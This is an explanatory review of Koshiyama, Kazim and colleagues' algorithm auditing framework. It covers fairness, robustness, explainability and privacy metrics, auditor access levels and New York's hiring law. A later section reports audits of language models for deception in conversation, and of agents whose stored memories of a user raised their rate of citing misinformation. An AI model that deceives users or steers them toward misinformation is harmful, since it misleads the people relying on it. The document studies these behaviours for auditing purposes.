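# Towards Algorithm Auditing: Koshiyama, Kazim and Colleagues' Framework for Auditing AI Risks

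## What the paper proposes and where it came from

Algorithm auditing means examining an algorithmic system, such as a program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, to find out whether it is legal, ethical and safe. In *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for such audits and survey the technical methods involved. They also argue that governments, businesses and society will require audits of algorithms, as they already do of company accounts, and that a new industry will grow up to supply them.

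The forecast is based mainly on scale. Koshiyama and colleagues expect "billions" of algorithms to make decisions in real time with little human intervention, in fields from medical treatment to employment. They call this phase "Big Algo", by analogy with Big Data. They write that concern has shifted from data protection, the worry of the last decade, to how algorithms behave. Companies fear fines and bad publicity, governments are legislating, and the authors expect audits to become a legal requirement in more and more places.

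The comparison with accounting has some historical basis. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recount how corporate auditors in the 1950s worked "around the computer", checking by hand while companies automated their accounts. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build internal controls into those systems, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led auditors to focus more on detecting fraud. Auditing practice changed in response to scandals and laws, roughly as Koshiyama and colleagues predict it will for algorithms. The analogy is weaker on standards, because financial auditors check accounts against established accounting rules, while many of the standards for algorithms did not yet exist.

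The algorithm auditing industry was already forming when Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues first wrote. In February 2021, The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* described it as growing. Three years later, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, still found the field "muddled and imprecise". The framework had an obvious use because much of what it offers is a common set of definitions.

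### Three versions

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues first released the framework in 2021 as a preprint, *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, on SSRN, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven published a short, 11-page version, *Algorithm Auditing*, in the April 2022 issue of the magazine *Computer*. The full, peer-reviewed article appeared in the journal *Royal Society Open Science* on 15 May 2024.

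*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, a separate paper by Akula and Garibay (2021), is easy to confuse with these. Its abstract closely parallels the preprint's, and it describes the same seven grades of auditor access. Neither Akula nor Garibay is an author of the preprint. Their reference list omits it but includes another article that Koshiyama co-wrote.

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues changed their opening examples between 2021 and 2024. The abstract of the 2021 *Towards Algorithm Auditing* begins with Volkswagen's emissions scandal and its $34.69 billion in fines, Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $450 million through a software glitch, and a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women. Investors rescued Knight and a rival later took it over, so the abstract is wrong to describe it as going bankrupt. The 2024 abstract keeps only the Amazon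 example and adds Google's photo software, which labelled a black couple as gorillas in 2015, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that spread racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter.

All three later examples concern learning systems and prejudice. The Volkswagen case was different because the company intended its software to cheat a test. A company willing to deceive a regulator would presumably try to deceive an auditor too, but without the Volkswagen example, the abstract no longer has a case of deliberate deceit.

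### Authors and funding

The 2024 article has twenty-two authors, two more than the preprint. The academics come from University College London (UCL), Edinburgh, Oxford, Alberta and several other universities. The others work or worked at Unilever, Cisco, the London Stock Exchange, the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, a barristers' chambers in Leeds, the UK tax authority HMRC and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. So the framework comes from people who build, buy and regulate algorithms. None of the listed affiliations is an organisation that represents people assessed by algorithms. Koshiyama and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the Cisco Research Centre to Koshiyama and Philip Treleaven.

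Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, the two lead authors, founded Holistic AI. Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021) declare this as a conflict of interest in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, where they describe the company as a risk management start-up whose services include AI auditing. By its own account Holistic AI began at UCL, and it now sells large companies a software platform for governing their AI. Its website offers a download of the *Towards Algorithm Auditing* preprint beside an invitation to book a call with an expert. The founders were therefore forecasting a market they were entering themselves, which bears on how independent such audits can be.

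### What counts as auditing

In 2021 Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues defined algorithm auditing as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring" an algorithm's safety, legality and ethics. Holistic AI credits that wording to the preprint, and Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim (2021) gave almost the same definition in *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, on the OECD's AI policy website. The 2024 article replaces "mitigating" with "monitoring" and adds that auditors do all this "by embedding appropriate socio-technical interventions" to manage the risks.

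The substitution adds the period after launch, when a system meets people and conditions that its developers did not test. Repair is still part of the auditor's work, since an "intervention" is a repair and the article has a long section on mitigation. Koshiyama and colleagues also use "audit" to mean the formal assurance that an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. This second sense is confusing, because a useful examination must be able to find that an algorithm falls short. It is clearer to use "audit" for the examination and "assurance" for the declaration that a good result can support.

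The authors divide the practice into four activities. Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants.

- Development: engineers build the tool and document how they did it.
- Assessment: an auditor evaluates how the tool behaves, for instance by comparing how often it recommends men and women.
- Mitigation: the developers change the tool to reduce a problem that the assessment found.
- Assurance: someone declares that the tool conforms to a standard, practice or regulation fixed in advance.

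Mitigation leads back to assessment because most repairs mean retraining the model, and the retrained model is in effect a new one that needs checking again. Development is the odd item on the list, since an accountant would not count keeping the books as part of auditing them. The most likely reason for including it is that auditors will later need the documents engineers write during development as evidence.

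### What the auditor examines

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues divide an algorithm into three components: data, model and development. The data are the algorithm's inputs, outputs and any simulated environment it learns in. The model is the mathematical formula, its settings and its objective. Development covers the design, documentation, building process, infrastructure and any open-source libraries.

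Koshiyama and colleagues give a historical reason for including data on the list. The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s followed rules written by people, so quality checks focused on the model and its development. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, so flaws in the examples can carry over into the rules.

Kazim and colleagues apply the three components to hiring. The auditor checks the data for protected characteristics such as sex, and for proxies that reveal them. Amazon's tool, for example, marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The auditor also checks the model for overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold for new applicants. For development, the auditor examines why the builders used each piece of information and whether they looked for differences between groups.

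The 2024 article also splits the building of a system into five stages. The right-hand column below applies them to the hiring tool.

| Stage | Main work | In a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data and task setup | Collecting and cleaning data, specifying the task | Gathering past applications; deciding whether to predict who gets hired or who performs well |
| Feature pre-processing | Selecting and transforming the variables | Turning CVs into years of experience, qualifications and test scores |
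| Model selection | Testing and comparing candidate models | Choosing the model that predicts best on applications it has not seen |
| Post-processing and reporting | Adding thresholds and explanations, reporting to stakeholders | Setting the score an applicant needs for an interview |
| Productionizing and deploying | Final reviews, monitoring, keeping records of results | Running the tool on live applications and tracking whom it recommends |

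Real projects move back and forth between the stages, particularly between pre-processing and post-processing. Koshiyama and colleagues set the five stages against four kinds of risk (robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy) in a grid of 20 cells, each containing a suggested check or safeguard. For example, the cell for fairness at the first stage contains population balance, which means checking whether the data represent each group adequately.

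### The notation

The framework uses five symbols, which the hiring tool can illustrate. The input, x, is the facts about an applicant. The true outcome that the tool should predict is y, which might be 1 if recruiters judged the applicant suitable and 0 if they did not. The model is f, and f(x) is its prediction for that applicant. The model's parameters, θ (theta), are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss function, L, measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome.

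Take a very simple model that adds 0.05 for each year of experience to 0.6 times a test score between 0 and 1. The parameters θ are then 0.05 and 0.6. An applicant with four years' experience and a test score of 0.5 gets

f(x) = 0.05 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

If recruiters judged this applicant suitable, y is 1. With squared error as the loss, L = (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Raising the second parameter to 0.9 raises the prediction to 0.65 and cuts the loss to about 0.12. Training repeats such adjustments over thousands of past applicants to find a θ that makes the average loss small. The full expression L(f_θ(x), y) therefore covers the data, the model, its settings and its goal. The authors later grade an auditor's access by how many of these pieces the auditor can see or use.

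A low loss shows only that the tool's outputs are close to y. If y records the choices of past recruiters, the tool achieves a low loss by copying those choices, including the prejudiced ones.

This is the notation of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The authors define "algorithm" far more broadly, to include random simulation, models of interacting agents, and programs that search for patterns without any answers to learn from. Programs of that last kind have no y, so checks that compare predictions with true outcomes can't be applied to them unchanged.

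### Earlier audit frameworks

Several groups had published audit frameworks before or alongside the preprint. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed an audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product launches. The staff judge the product against the company's declared AI principles and produce documents at every stage, and the company can abandon the product based on their findings. Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis, a methodical search for ways a design could go wrong, from aerospace.

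*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) starts from the people affected. The auditor lists everyone with a stake in the system and what each has to lose, scores the algorithm on a set of metrics, and fills in a "relevancy matrix" showing how much each metric matters to each interest. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, 2021) approaches auditing from ethics.

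Kazim and colleagues argue that their framework is more complete than its rivals. They credit Raji and colleagues with tying audits to the way businesses work, but criticize them for not addressing specific technical areas, such as explainability and robustness. They also say that Mökander and Floridi do not engage with AI engineering.

The objection to Raji and colleagues is about half right. Their framework does leave the choice of measurements open, and Brown and colleagues also thought it too high-level to use without further guidance. But Raji and colleagues want auditors inside the company because outsiders cannot see training data or intermediate models, and their failure analysis starts from known problems with both. Such an audit has plenty of room for technical checks, though the framework doesn't list them. The objection to Mökander and Floridi describes a difference of subject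 more than a defect. Kazim and colleagues also fault two other works on the same ground, but these are hardly rivals, since Munoko and colleagues (2020) wrote about accountants' use of AI and Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) about a method of design.

Kazim and colleagues do not discuss the early 2021 article by Brown and colleagues, which most challenges their argument. Its metrics include statistical and societal bias, accuracy, stability, explainability and data security, which are most of the technical topics that Koshiyama and colleagues cover. The later framework gives more detail on method, with formulas and named techniques for each stage of development, but Brown and colleagues pay more attention to how a system is used. They point out that a lending tool may do harm through the way a loan officer acts on the score, so two technically identical systems can deserve different verdicts.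 In the five stages above, the only impact explicitly evaluated is the effect on the business, although Koshiyama and colleagues mention human rights and social impact assessments later, under governance.

Kazim and colleagues concede that a technical assessment is only one part of a comprehensive audit. The 2024 article does not take the comparison further, and its 128 references include none of these three frameworks.

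## The four risks and how the framework measures them

Koshiyama and colleagues use the term "verticals" for their four kinds of risk. They chose these as the "most mature and impactful" criteria from an engineering point of view, so the list partly reflects what engineers already knew how to measure. Loss of skills among staff who come to rely on a tool, for example, appears only later, in a table of unknown risks.

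Alongside the grid of checks described earlier, Koshiyama and colleagues provide a grid of repairs for a system that the auditor can see in full. The two grids overlap. Both include rate-limiting, which caps how many queries a user can send, and the grid of checks also includes differential privacy and fairness constraints, which the paper elsewhere lists as repairs. An auditor has to turn entries like these into questions, such as whether the developers set a cap and how high it is.

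### Robustness

A system lacks robustness if it makes many mistakes, fails when conditions change, or is easy to tamper with. Koshiyama and colleagues divide robustness into accuracy, resilience to attack, general safety, and reliability, and give formulas for the first three.

The measure of accuracy is expected loss:

E[L(y; f(x))] ≈ the average of L(y; f(x)) over the validation data

Here L is the loss, as before, and E is the average over every case the system might process. Nobody can observe all those cases, so the auditor averages over validation data, examples the developers kept out of training. The estimate is only good if future cases resemble those examples. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes over time (concept drift), the system can perform worse than it did in validation.

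For resilience to attack, the measure is adversarial risk:

E[max L(y; f(x + δ))], with the maximum taken over every δ in Δ(x)

The symbol δ (delta) is a small change to the input, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the auditor allows. For each case, the auditor finds the allowed change that does the most damage, then averages that damage across all cases.

The simple hiring model described earlier adds 0.05 for each year of experience to 0.6 times a test score. Suppose one applicant is suitable (y = 1) and has four years' experience and a test score of 0.5, while another is unsuitable (y = 0) and has two years' experience and the same test score. The model's outputs are 0.5 for the suitable applicant and 0.4 for the unsuitable one. With squared error, the losses are 0.25 and 0.16, so the expected loss is about 0.21. If each test score can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the worst case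 lowers the suitable applicant's output to 0.44 and raises the unsuitable applicant's to 0.46, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. The losses become 0.31 and 0.21, and the adversarial risk is about 0.26.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Δ(x), which the formula does not specify. For photographs, a common choice is any change too small for a person to notice. For job applications, the auditor has to decide what counts as realistic manipulation, such as stuffing a CV with keywords, and should state that choice along with the result.

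The formula for general safety is a "verification bound". The auditor writes down a rule, for instance that extra experience must never lower an applicant's score, and calculates the proportion of inputs close to a given case that satisfy it. Even if a thousand out of a thousand sampled inputs satisfied the rule, that would not prove it always holds. Some of the techniques Koshiyama and colleagues list under formal verification, such as satisfiability modulo theories, can provide a proof because they use logic instead of sampling.

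In the framework's grid of checks, adversarial testing is part of the post-processing and reporting stage. A corresponding fix is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data.

### Fairness

Most of the sources of bias that Koshiyama and colleagues describe lie in the training data. Old records may reflect past prejudice or hold too few examples from a minority group. The recorded facts may also be less informative about that group, and a neighbourhood can act as a proxy for race. Feedback loops make the bias worse. If police patrol an area more because of its crime figures, they will record more crime there, and the higher figures will seem to justify the patrols.

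An auditor can check whether a system treats similar individuals alike or whether some measure is equal across groups. Both of the article's fairness formulas compare groups. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 200 people, and recruiters have separately judged who is suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 40 |
| Applicants picked | 45 | 30 |
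| Suitable applicants picked | 40 | 24 |
| Selection rate | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate (share of suitable applicants picked) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate (share of unsuitable applicants picked) | 5/50 = 0.10 | 6/60 = 0.10 |

Two of the usual measures compare selection rates. As Holistic AI's *Equality of Outcome metrics* explains, statistical parity takes the difference between the rates and disparate impact takes their ratio:

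Statistical parity difference = 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15

Impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

Average odds difference compares the tool's errors:

½ × [(0.10 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.60)] = 0.10

An impact ratio of 0.67 would fail the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign in US employment practice. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the rule a crude test and points out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The rule also does not account for the number of applicants. Kazim and colleagues list an alternative that flags a gap of more than two standard deviations. In the usual form of that test, the gap here is about 2.2 standard deviations. With 40 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the gap would be about 1.4 standard deviations and the tool would pass.

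The measures can disagree for several reasons. The simplest is that when few people succeed, the difference between two groups' success rates is small even if their ratio is far from 1. A tool that picks 3% of one group and 2% of another has the same impact ratio as the example, 0.67, but a parity difference of only 0.01.

Selection rates and error rates also measure different things. A perfect tool would pick all 50 suitable applicants in group A and all 40 in group B. Its average odds difference would be zero, but its parity difference would be 0.10. In general, a group's selection rate is

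TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of the group that is suitable. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates still differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in p. So when the groups differ in p, a tool that is any better than chance cannot equalise both the error rates and the selection rates.

Equal error rates can conflict with another reasonable standard, that a positive decision should be equally reliable for everyone. If the tool had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 for both groups, it would pick 45 people in group A, of whom 40 (89%) were suitable, and 38 in group B, of whom 32 (84%) were suitable. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes the best-known dispute of this kind, over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS's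 designers had made it fair in the sense that its predictions were equally reliable across groups, but a later study found it unfair by its error rates. Koshiyama and colleagues accept that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, and they leave the choice of definition to each case.

Average odds difference also has a weakness, because the two gaps it averages can cancel out. Suppose the tool picks 40 of the 50 suitable applicants in group A and none of the unsuitable ones, while in group B it picks 24 of the 40 suitable applicants and 12 of the 60 unsuitable ones. The gap between the groups is −0.20 for suitable applicants and +0.20 for unsuitable ones, so the average odds difference is zero. The impact ratio is 0.90, which also looks acceptable. Yet a suitable applicant has an 80% chance of being picked in group A and a 60% chance in group B. An auditor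 should therefore report the two gaps separately.

Koshiyama and colleagues connect average odds difference with equality of opportunity and statistical parity with equality of outcome. They explain equality of outcome as equal scores across groups "if ability across groups is equal". Statistical parity drops that condition and compares selection rates regardless of ability, so the perfect tool above would fail it. Ignoring ability can still be an advantage. If the recruiters underrated group B, their mistakes are in y and distort the average odds difference, but they don't affect the comparison of selection rates.

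The grid's bias metric assessment consists of calculating such measures. One repair at the same stage, "calibrated odds", adjusts a finished model's outputs to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

### Explainability

An applicant who cannot find out why a tool rejected her has little basis for contesting the decision, and developers who don't know why will struggle to find the fault. Some laws already require reasons. Koshiyama and colleagues note that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, credit agencies and firms such as FICO give a list of reasons, generally no more than four.

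Their definitions are confusing here. They distinguish explainability from interpretability and define explainability as how far people can put a system's internal mechanics into human terms. In the next sentence they assign the mechanics to interpretability. Their classification of explanations is clearer, and it rests on two distinctions:

- An explanation is built in ("intrinsic") if people can read it directly from the model. It is after the fact ("post-facto") if someone applies a separate technique to the model's outputs.
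- A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, which is mainly useful to designers and researchers. A local one accounts for a single decision, which is what an applicant or a court needs.

The simple hiring model has built-in global and local explanations. Globally, each year of experience adds 0.05 and a perfect test score adds 0.6. Locally, an applicant with four years' experience and a test score of 0.5 gets 0.2 for experience and 0.3 for the test. A neural network with millions of parameters cannot be explained this way, so auditors use after-the-fact methods. Permutation importance, a global method, shuffles one variable's values among the applicants and measures how much accuracy falls. LIME, a local method, fits a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single case. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to their contributions.

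An after-the-fact explanation can be wrong because it only approximates what the model does. An auditor can measure how closely LIME's simple model reproduces the original model's predictions, and check whether two nearly identical applicants get similar explanations. Koshiyama and colleagues name the accuracy and stability of explanations as things to test, but give no formula or threshold for either.

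A basic check in the grid is the dictionary of variables, which states what each input means. Without one, an auditor could learn that "variable 17" matters most but not know what it measures. The grid's suggested repair is a recourse interface at deployment, which tells people what would change their result. If the hiring tool's cut-off were 0.6, the applicant above could pass with two more years of experience or a test score of 0.67.

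### Privacy

A model can reveal facts about the people in its training data without anyone breaking into the database. The standard procedure for the data themselves is a data protection impact assessment, a structured review that the law formalises in the EU, the UK, Brazil and elsewhere. Koshiyama and colleagues include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, under both privacy and robustness, though it mostly threatens how well a model works.

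To test the model, the auditor plays the part of an attacker. The main attacks are:

- **Membership inference:** finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- **Property inference:** learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women among past applicants.
- **Model inversion:** working backwards from outputs to reconstruct sensitive inputs.
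- **Model extraction:** building a copy of the model from its answers.

Extraction is very easy with the simple hiring model. An attacker who knows its form submits an applicant with one year of experience and a test score of zero, and the model returns 0.05. For a second applicant with no experience and a perfect score, it returns 0.6. These two outputs give the attacker both parameters. Copying a large model takes far more queries, which is why rate-limiting is one of the repairs at deployment.

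The grid lists model inversion as the privacy check at the post-processing stage. The article gives no formula for privacy, but an auditor can report how often an attack succeeds compared with guessing. If half the records in a membership test were in the training data, an attack that is right 52% of the time reveals almost nothing, while one that is right 90% of the time exposes a serious leak. Koshiyama and colleagues want the auditor to specify how much access the attacker has, whether the attack comes during training or use, and whether it is passive or active. These details matter because a system that withstands one attacker may not withstand a better-equipped one.

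### Trade-offs between the risks

A fix for one risk can make another worse. Koshiyama and colleagues show this with a series of charts that illustrate the method. They report no audit of a deployed system and state that the article has no additional data.

One chart plots possible configurations of an algorithm by accuracy and statistical parity. Parity must be between −0.1 and 0.1 and accuracy at least 0.53, which leaves three usable configurations. The accuracy minimum is low, since tossing a coin would average 0.5. The hiring tool in the worked example is right about 163 of 200 applicants but would fail because its parity difference is 0.15. A perfectly accurate tool would be exactly on the parity limit, and it would fail if 55 people in group A were suitable instead of 50. A fixed parity limit can therefore rule out the most accurate option.

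The choice of limits therefore matters as much as the measurement. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest setting them by consulting the business, end users, standards and regulations. The end users of a hiring tool are recruiters, so this suggestion leaves out job applicants.

Another chart ranks 20 variables by importance. Keeping only those that score above 0.025 leaves 8, so the company needs less personal information and the model becomes easier to explain. Koshiyama and colleagues warn that the smaller model could also be easier to reverse-engineer. In a further chart, they score each variable by its effect on accuracy and average odds difference. Variables J and K improve accuracy without adding much bias, and G and H contribute so little that the developers could drop them.

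In the mortgage example, sex is not an input to the model, but when Koshiyama and colleagues calculate variable importance separately for men and women, loan amount and especially income matter more for women. This does not establish discrimination, but it is a reason to investigate further. If the model is a fixed formula, it gives the same score to a man and a woman whose other details match, so the difference in importance must come from how incomes, loans and other details are distributed in the two groups. The auditor would then need to find out whether some of those details are acting as proxies for sex.

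That analysis requires data on the applicants' sex, so privacy and fairness conflict here. Anonymising the data protects applicants' privacy, but if it removes sex and race, nobody can calculate selection rates by group.

The charts also cast doubt on the common claim that simpler models are easier to explain but less accurate, which Koshiyama and colleagues call "highly debatable" in practice. A linear model may be the most accurate, but only after so much processing of its variables that people can no longer follow it.

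### Text generators and agents

Expected loss, adversarial risk and average odds difference all require a true outcome, y, which open-ended text seldom has. For example, an auditor could not have calculated a loss for Tay, the chatbot in the article's abstract, because there was no list of correct tweets to compare its tweets with.

One solution is to replace y with written rules and a judge. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft tool for audits of this kind and try it on deception in conversation. Six of their ten criteria cover things a system should not do, such as inventing evidence, and four cover things it should do when the situation calls for them, such as admitting uncertainty. A language model playing the user held 120 six-turn conversations with each system. Another language model judged a conversation compliant only if it met every criterion that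 applied. The percentages below are the shares of conversations that each judge marked as compliant.

| Judge | Auditing GPT-5.5 | Auditing Opus 4.7 | Auditing Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Within each column, the three judges read the same conversations. GPT-5.5 comes first when it is the judge and last when Grok 4.3 is. Chance does not explain this, because when GPT-5.5 judged its own 120 conversations five more times, the result stayed between 81% and 83%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations.

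This kind of audit can use the same averaging as expected loss, with the judge's verdict in place of the loss. But the framework lacks a check on the judge. Koshiyama and colleagues do include data collection and labelling among their checks, and a recruiter's opinion of an applicant is also a fallible judgement. However, they do not tell auditors to have a second judge score the same cases, which is how Fogliato and colleagues exposed the problem.

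Agents, which use tools such as web search to carry out tasks, have more parts to examine. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, and only the agent's memory of the user changed. Across 3,000 trials, a one-sentence memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised by 33 to 39 percentage points the chance that the publisher would be among the first three sources cited. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. A memory of the user's distrust of mainstream media, together with a theory about the integrity of the election, raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate of citing a misinformation article from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited a misinformation article.

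This is close to the framework's robustness test, in which the auditor changes an input by a chosen δ and measures the effect. Hagar's test needs no y, because it compares each answer with a matched answer from the same model without the memory. It needs repeated runs, though, since these models can answer the same question differently each time. An audit before launch could also miss the problem, because an agent builds up memories while people use it. And a fairness measure would not settle whether the agent did anything wrong. Readers may be glad to see a publisher they like cited, but giving a conspiracy theory to someone who distrusts the press serves them poorly.

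Explanations carry over less well to agents. *From Features to Actions* (2026) reports that methods for ranking inputs by importance gave stable results for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose why an agent's task had failed. Scoring each run's step-by-step record against a rubric did locate the failures. Agents lost consistent track of the task's state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Koshiyama and colleagues recommend keeping a record of results after launch, but an auditor of agents also needs a record of the steps that led to those results.

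## How much of a system the auditor may see

Many of the tests described so far need something a company may be reluctant to share, such as its training data, recruiters' verdicts on past applicants or the model itself. Engineers usually describe an auditor's access as either white-box, with full knowledge of the model and its data, or black-box, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Koshiyama and colleagues find this division too crude because access comes in "shades of grey", so they propose seven levels. They argue that a finer scale shows which tests an auditor can run with a given amount of disclosure. It should also help companies and regulators decide how much disclosure a system warrants.

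### The seven levels

Each level lets the auditor see or use more of the earlier expression L(f_θ(x), y), from the inputs x to the loss function L. The table applies the levels to the hiring tool.

| Level | What the auditor has | Tests this adds | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Documents and answers about how developers built the tool | Checklists | The model and its data |
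| 2. Model access (black-box) | The ability to submit invented applicants; perhaps the names and ranges of the variables | Adversarial attacks; finding which variables matter | Real applications |
| 3. Input access | The applications in the training and validation data, and the tool's predictions for them | Impact ratio; membership inference | Who was suitable |
| 4. Outcome access ("grey-box") | The recruiters' verdicts on those applicants | Average odds difference; concept drift; accuracy of explanations | The parameters |
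| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change the parameters | Stability of scores, explanations and bias measures | The type of model and its loss function |
| 6. Learning goal | The loss function | Stress tests; trade-offs between bias and loss | The type of model |
| 7. White-box | Everything the developers have | Review of how developers chose, built and secured the model | Very little |

A Level 1 auditor can ask whether the developers looked for differences between men and women, but has to rely on their account of the results. At Level 2, the auditor can submit two invented CVs that differ only in the word "women's" and compare the scores. This could expose a bias but would not show how many real applicants it affects.

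At Level 3, the auditor has the real applications and can calculate the impact ratio, which was 0.67 in the earlier example. The auditor cannot yet calculate the average odds difference, because it depends on who was suitable. It was 0.10 in the example, but the same number of picks (45 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B) could also produce a difference of zero. Suppose 40 applicants in group A and 20 in group B were suitable, and the tool picked 36 and 18 of them. In each group, it would have picked 90% of the suitable applicants and 15% of the unsuitable ones. To tell these two cases apart, an auditor needs the recruiters' verdicts, which are available at Level 4.

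At Level 5, the auditor can change the model's parameters without knowing what kind of model it is. The auditor could, for example, raise the weight on the test score slightly to see whether that changes who gets picked. Level 6 adds the loss function, so the auditor can retrain the model towards the developers' goal and measure how much accuracy a fairer version would lose. At Level 7, the auditor also knows the type of model and can ask why the developers chose it over the alternatives.

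According to Koshiyama and colleagues, with each higher level on the scale, the auditor's findings become more accurate and detailed and the company conceals less. Their summary table follows this pattern only loosely. It gives the same ratings to Levels 2 and 3 (high concealment, medium detail) and to Levels 5 and 6 (medium concealment, high detail). They also write in one sentence that reports become less detailed as the levels rise, but this is probably a slip, since they write the opposite in an earlier passage.

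The fixed order of the levels is a more serious problem. Levels 3 and 4 add data about applicants, and Levels 5 and 6 add control over the model. A company might let an auditor adjust the model but withhold applicants' records to protect their privacy, and none of the seven levels allows for this. How much an auditor can learn at a given level also depends on the model. Two queries were enough to copy the simple hiring model, so little about it would be hidden from an auditor even at Level 2.

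### Matching levels to systems

The summary table also lists a typical application and a suitable kind of oversight for each level. Sales forecasting is the example for Level 1, recruitment for Level 3, credit scoring for Level 4 and self-driving vehicles for Level 7.

Placing recruitment at Level 3 conflicts with the authors' earlier work. In 2021, Kazim and colleagues, including Koshiyama, called recruitment high-risk and recommended a "high-level audit" for it. Yet in a rough guide for non-technical readers, Koshiyama and colleagues recommend grey-box access for medium risks and white-box access for medium to high ones. Level 3 allows less access than grey-box, so recruitment would be a medium risk at most under this guide.

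The two positions are partly compatible, because Kazim and colleagues also distinguish between uses. They see less risk in a simple tool that removes unqualified applicants early on than in one that decides who gets a final interview. Level 3 might be enough for the early filter, but an auditor limited to it could not check whether the later tool overlooks suitable women more often than suitable men.

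The table recommends internal auditing for Level 7. Koshiyama and colleagues reason that full disclosure to outsiders may require agreements on confidentiality, data sharing and intellectual property. As a result, the auditors with the most access are the least independent. This is a more serious problem for self-driving vehicles, the typical application at this level, because they can injure people who never chose to use them.

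Confidentiality is an obstacle, but other industries have found ways around it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. An AI company could host outside auditors in a secure room on its own premises. It could also let them run tests through a remote interface that prevents them from copying the model, though in 2024 designing such interfaces was still an open research problem. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to prefer internal auditors, though it does call for safeguards.

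The scale also omits the applicants' sex, race or other group membership, which every comparison between groups requires. The input x contains only the facts the model uses, and developers often remove protected characteristics from it. A Level 3 auditor of such a tool could have every application and still be unable to calculate the impact ratio. Even Level 7 doesn't guarantee this information, since the developers may never have collected it.

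### What New York's law requires

Koshiyama and colleagues apply their scale to two laws. One of them is Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which they write requires outcome access (Level 4) so that auditors can measure differences between groups.

New York City's rules require less than that. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the auditor must at least calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Neither calculation uses true outcomes. The hiring example would require only four numbers, the number of applicants and the number selected in each of the two groups.

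Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of employers' actual use of the tool. They may use test data only when the records are too few for a statistically significant audit. An auditor could therefore satisfy the rules without running the tool.

Koshiyama and colleagues may have mixed up two senses of "outcome". At Level 4, the word means the true answer the tool should have predicted. When they describe the law as measuring "subgroup differences in outcomes", the word means who was selected. Their table puts tests of bias in outcome at Level 3. But Level 3 is also a poor fit, because it includes the training data and the ability to query the model, neither of which the New York auditor needs.

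An auditor working only from records can't change one word in a CV to see whether the score moves. The records may also reflect more than the tool's output. In DCWP's example of a selection rate, 40 of 100 Hispanic women are selected for an interview "after use of" the tool, so a recruiter's judgement may have affected the number. The rate is useful for finding out how applicants fare, but less useful for deciding whether the tool or the recruiter needs correcting.

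The New York auditor also depends on the group data that the seven levels leave out. People whose sex or race is unknown do not count towards the ratios, although the auditor must report how many there are. One of DCWP's illustrative audits includes 2,571 men and women and leaves out another 250 people. In that audit, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the employer rejected, the ratio would fall to 0.51. This is unlikely, but the auditor could not rule it out from the published figures.

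### What the Digital Services Act allows

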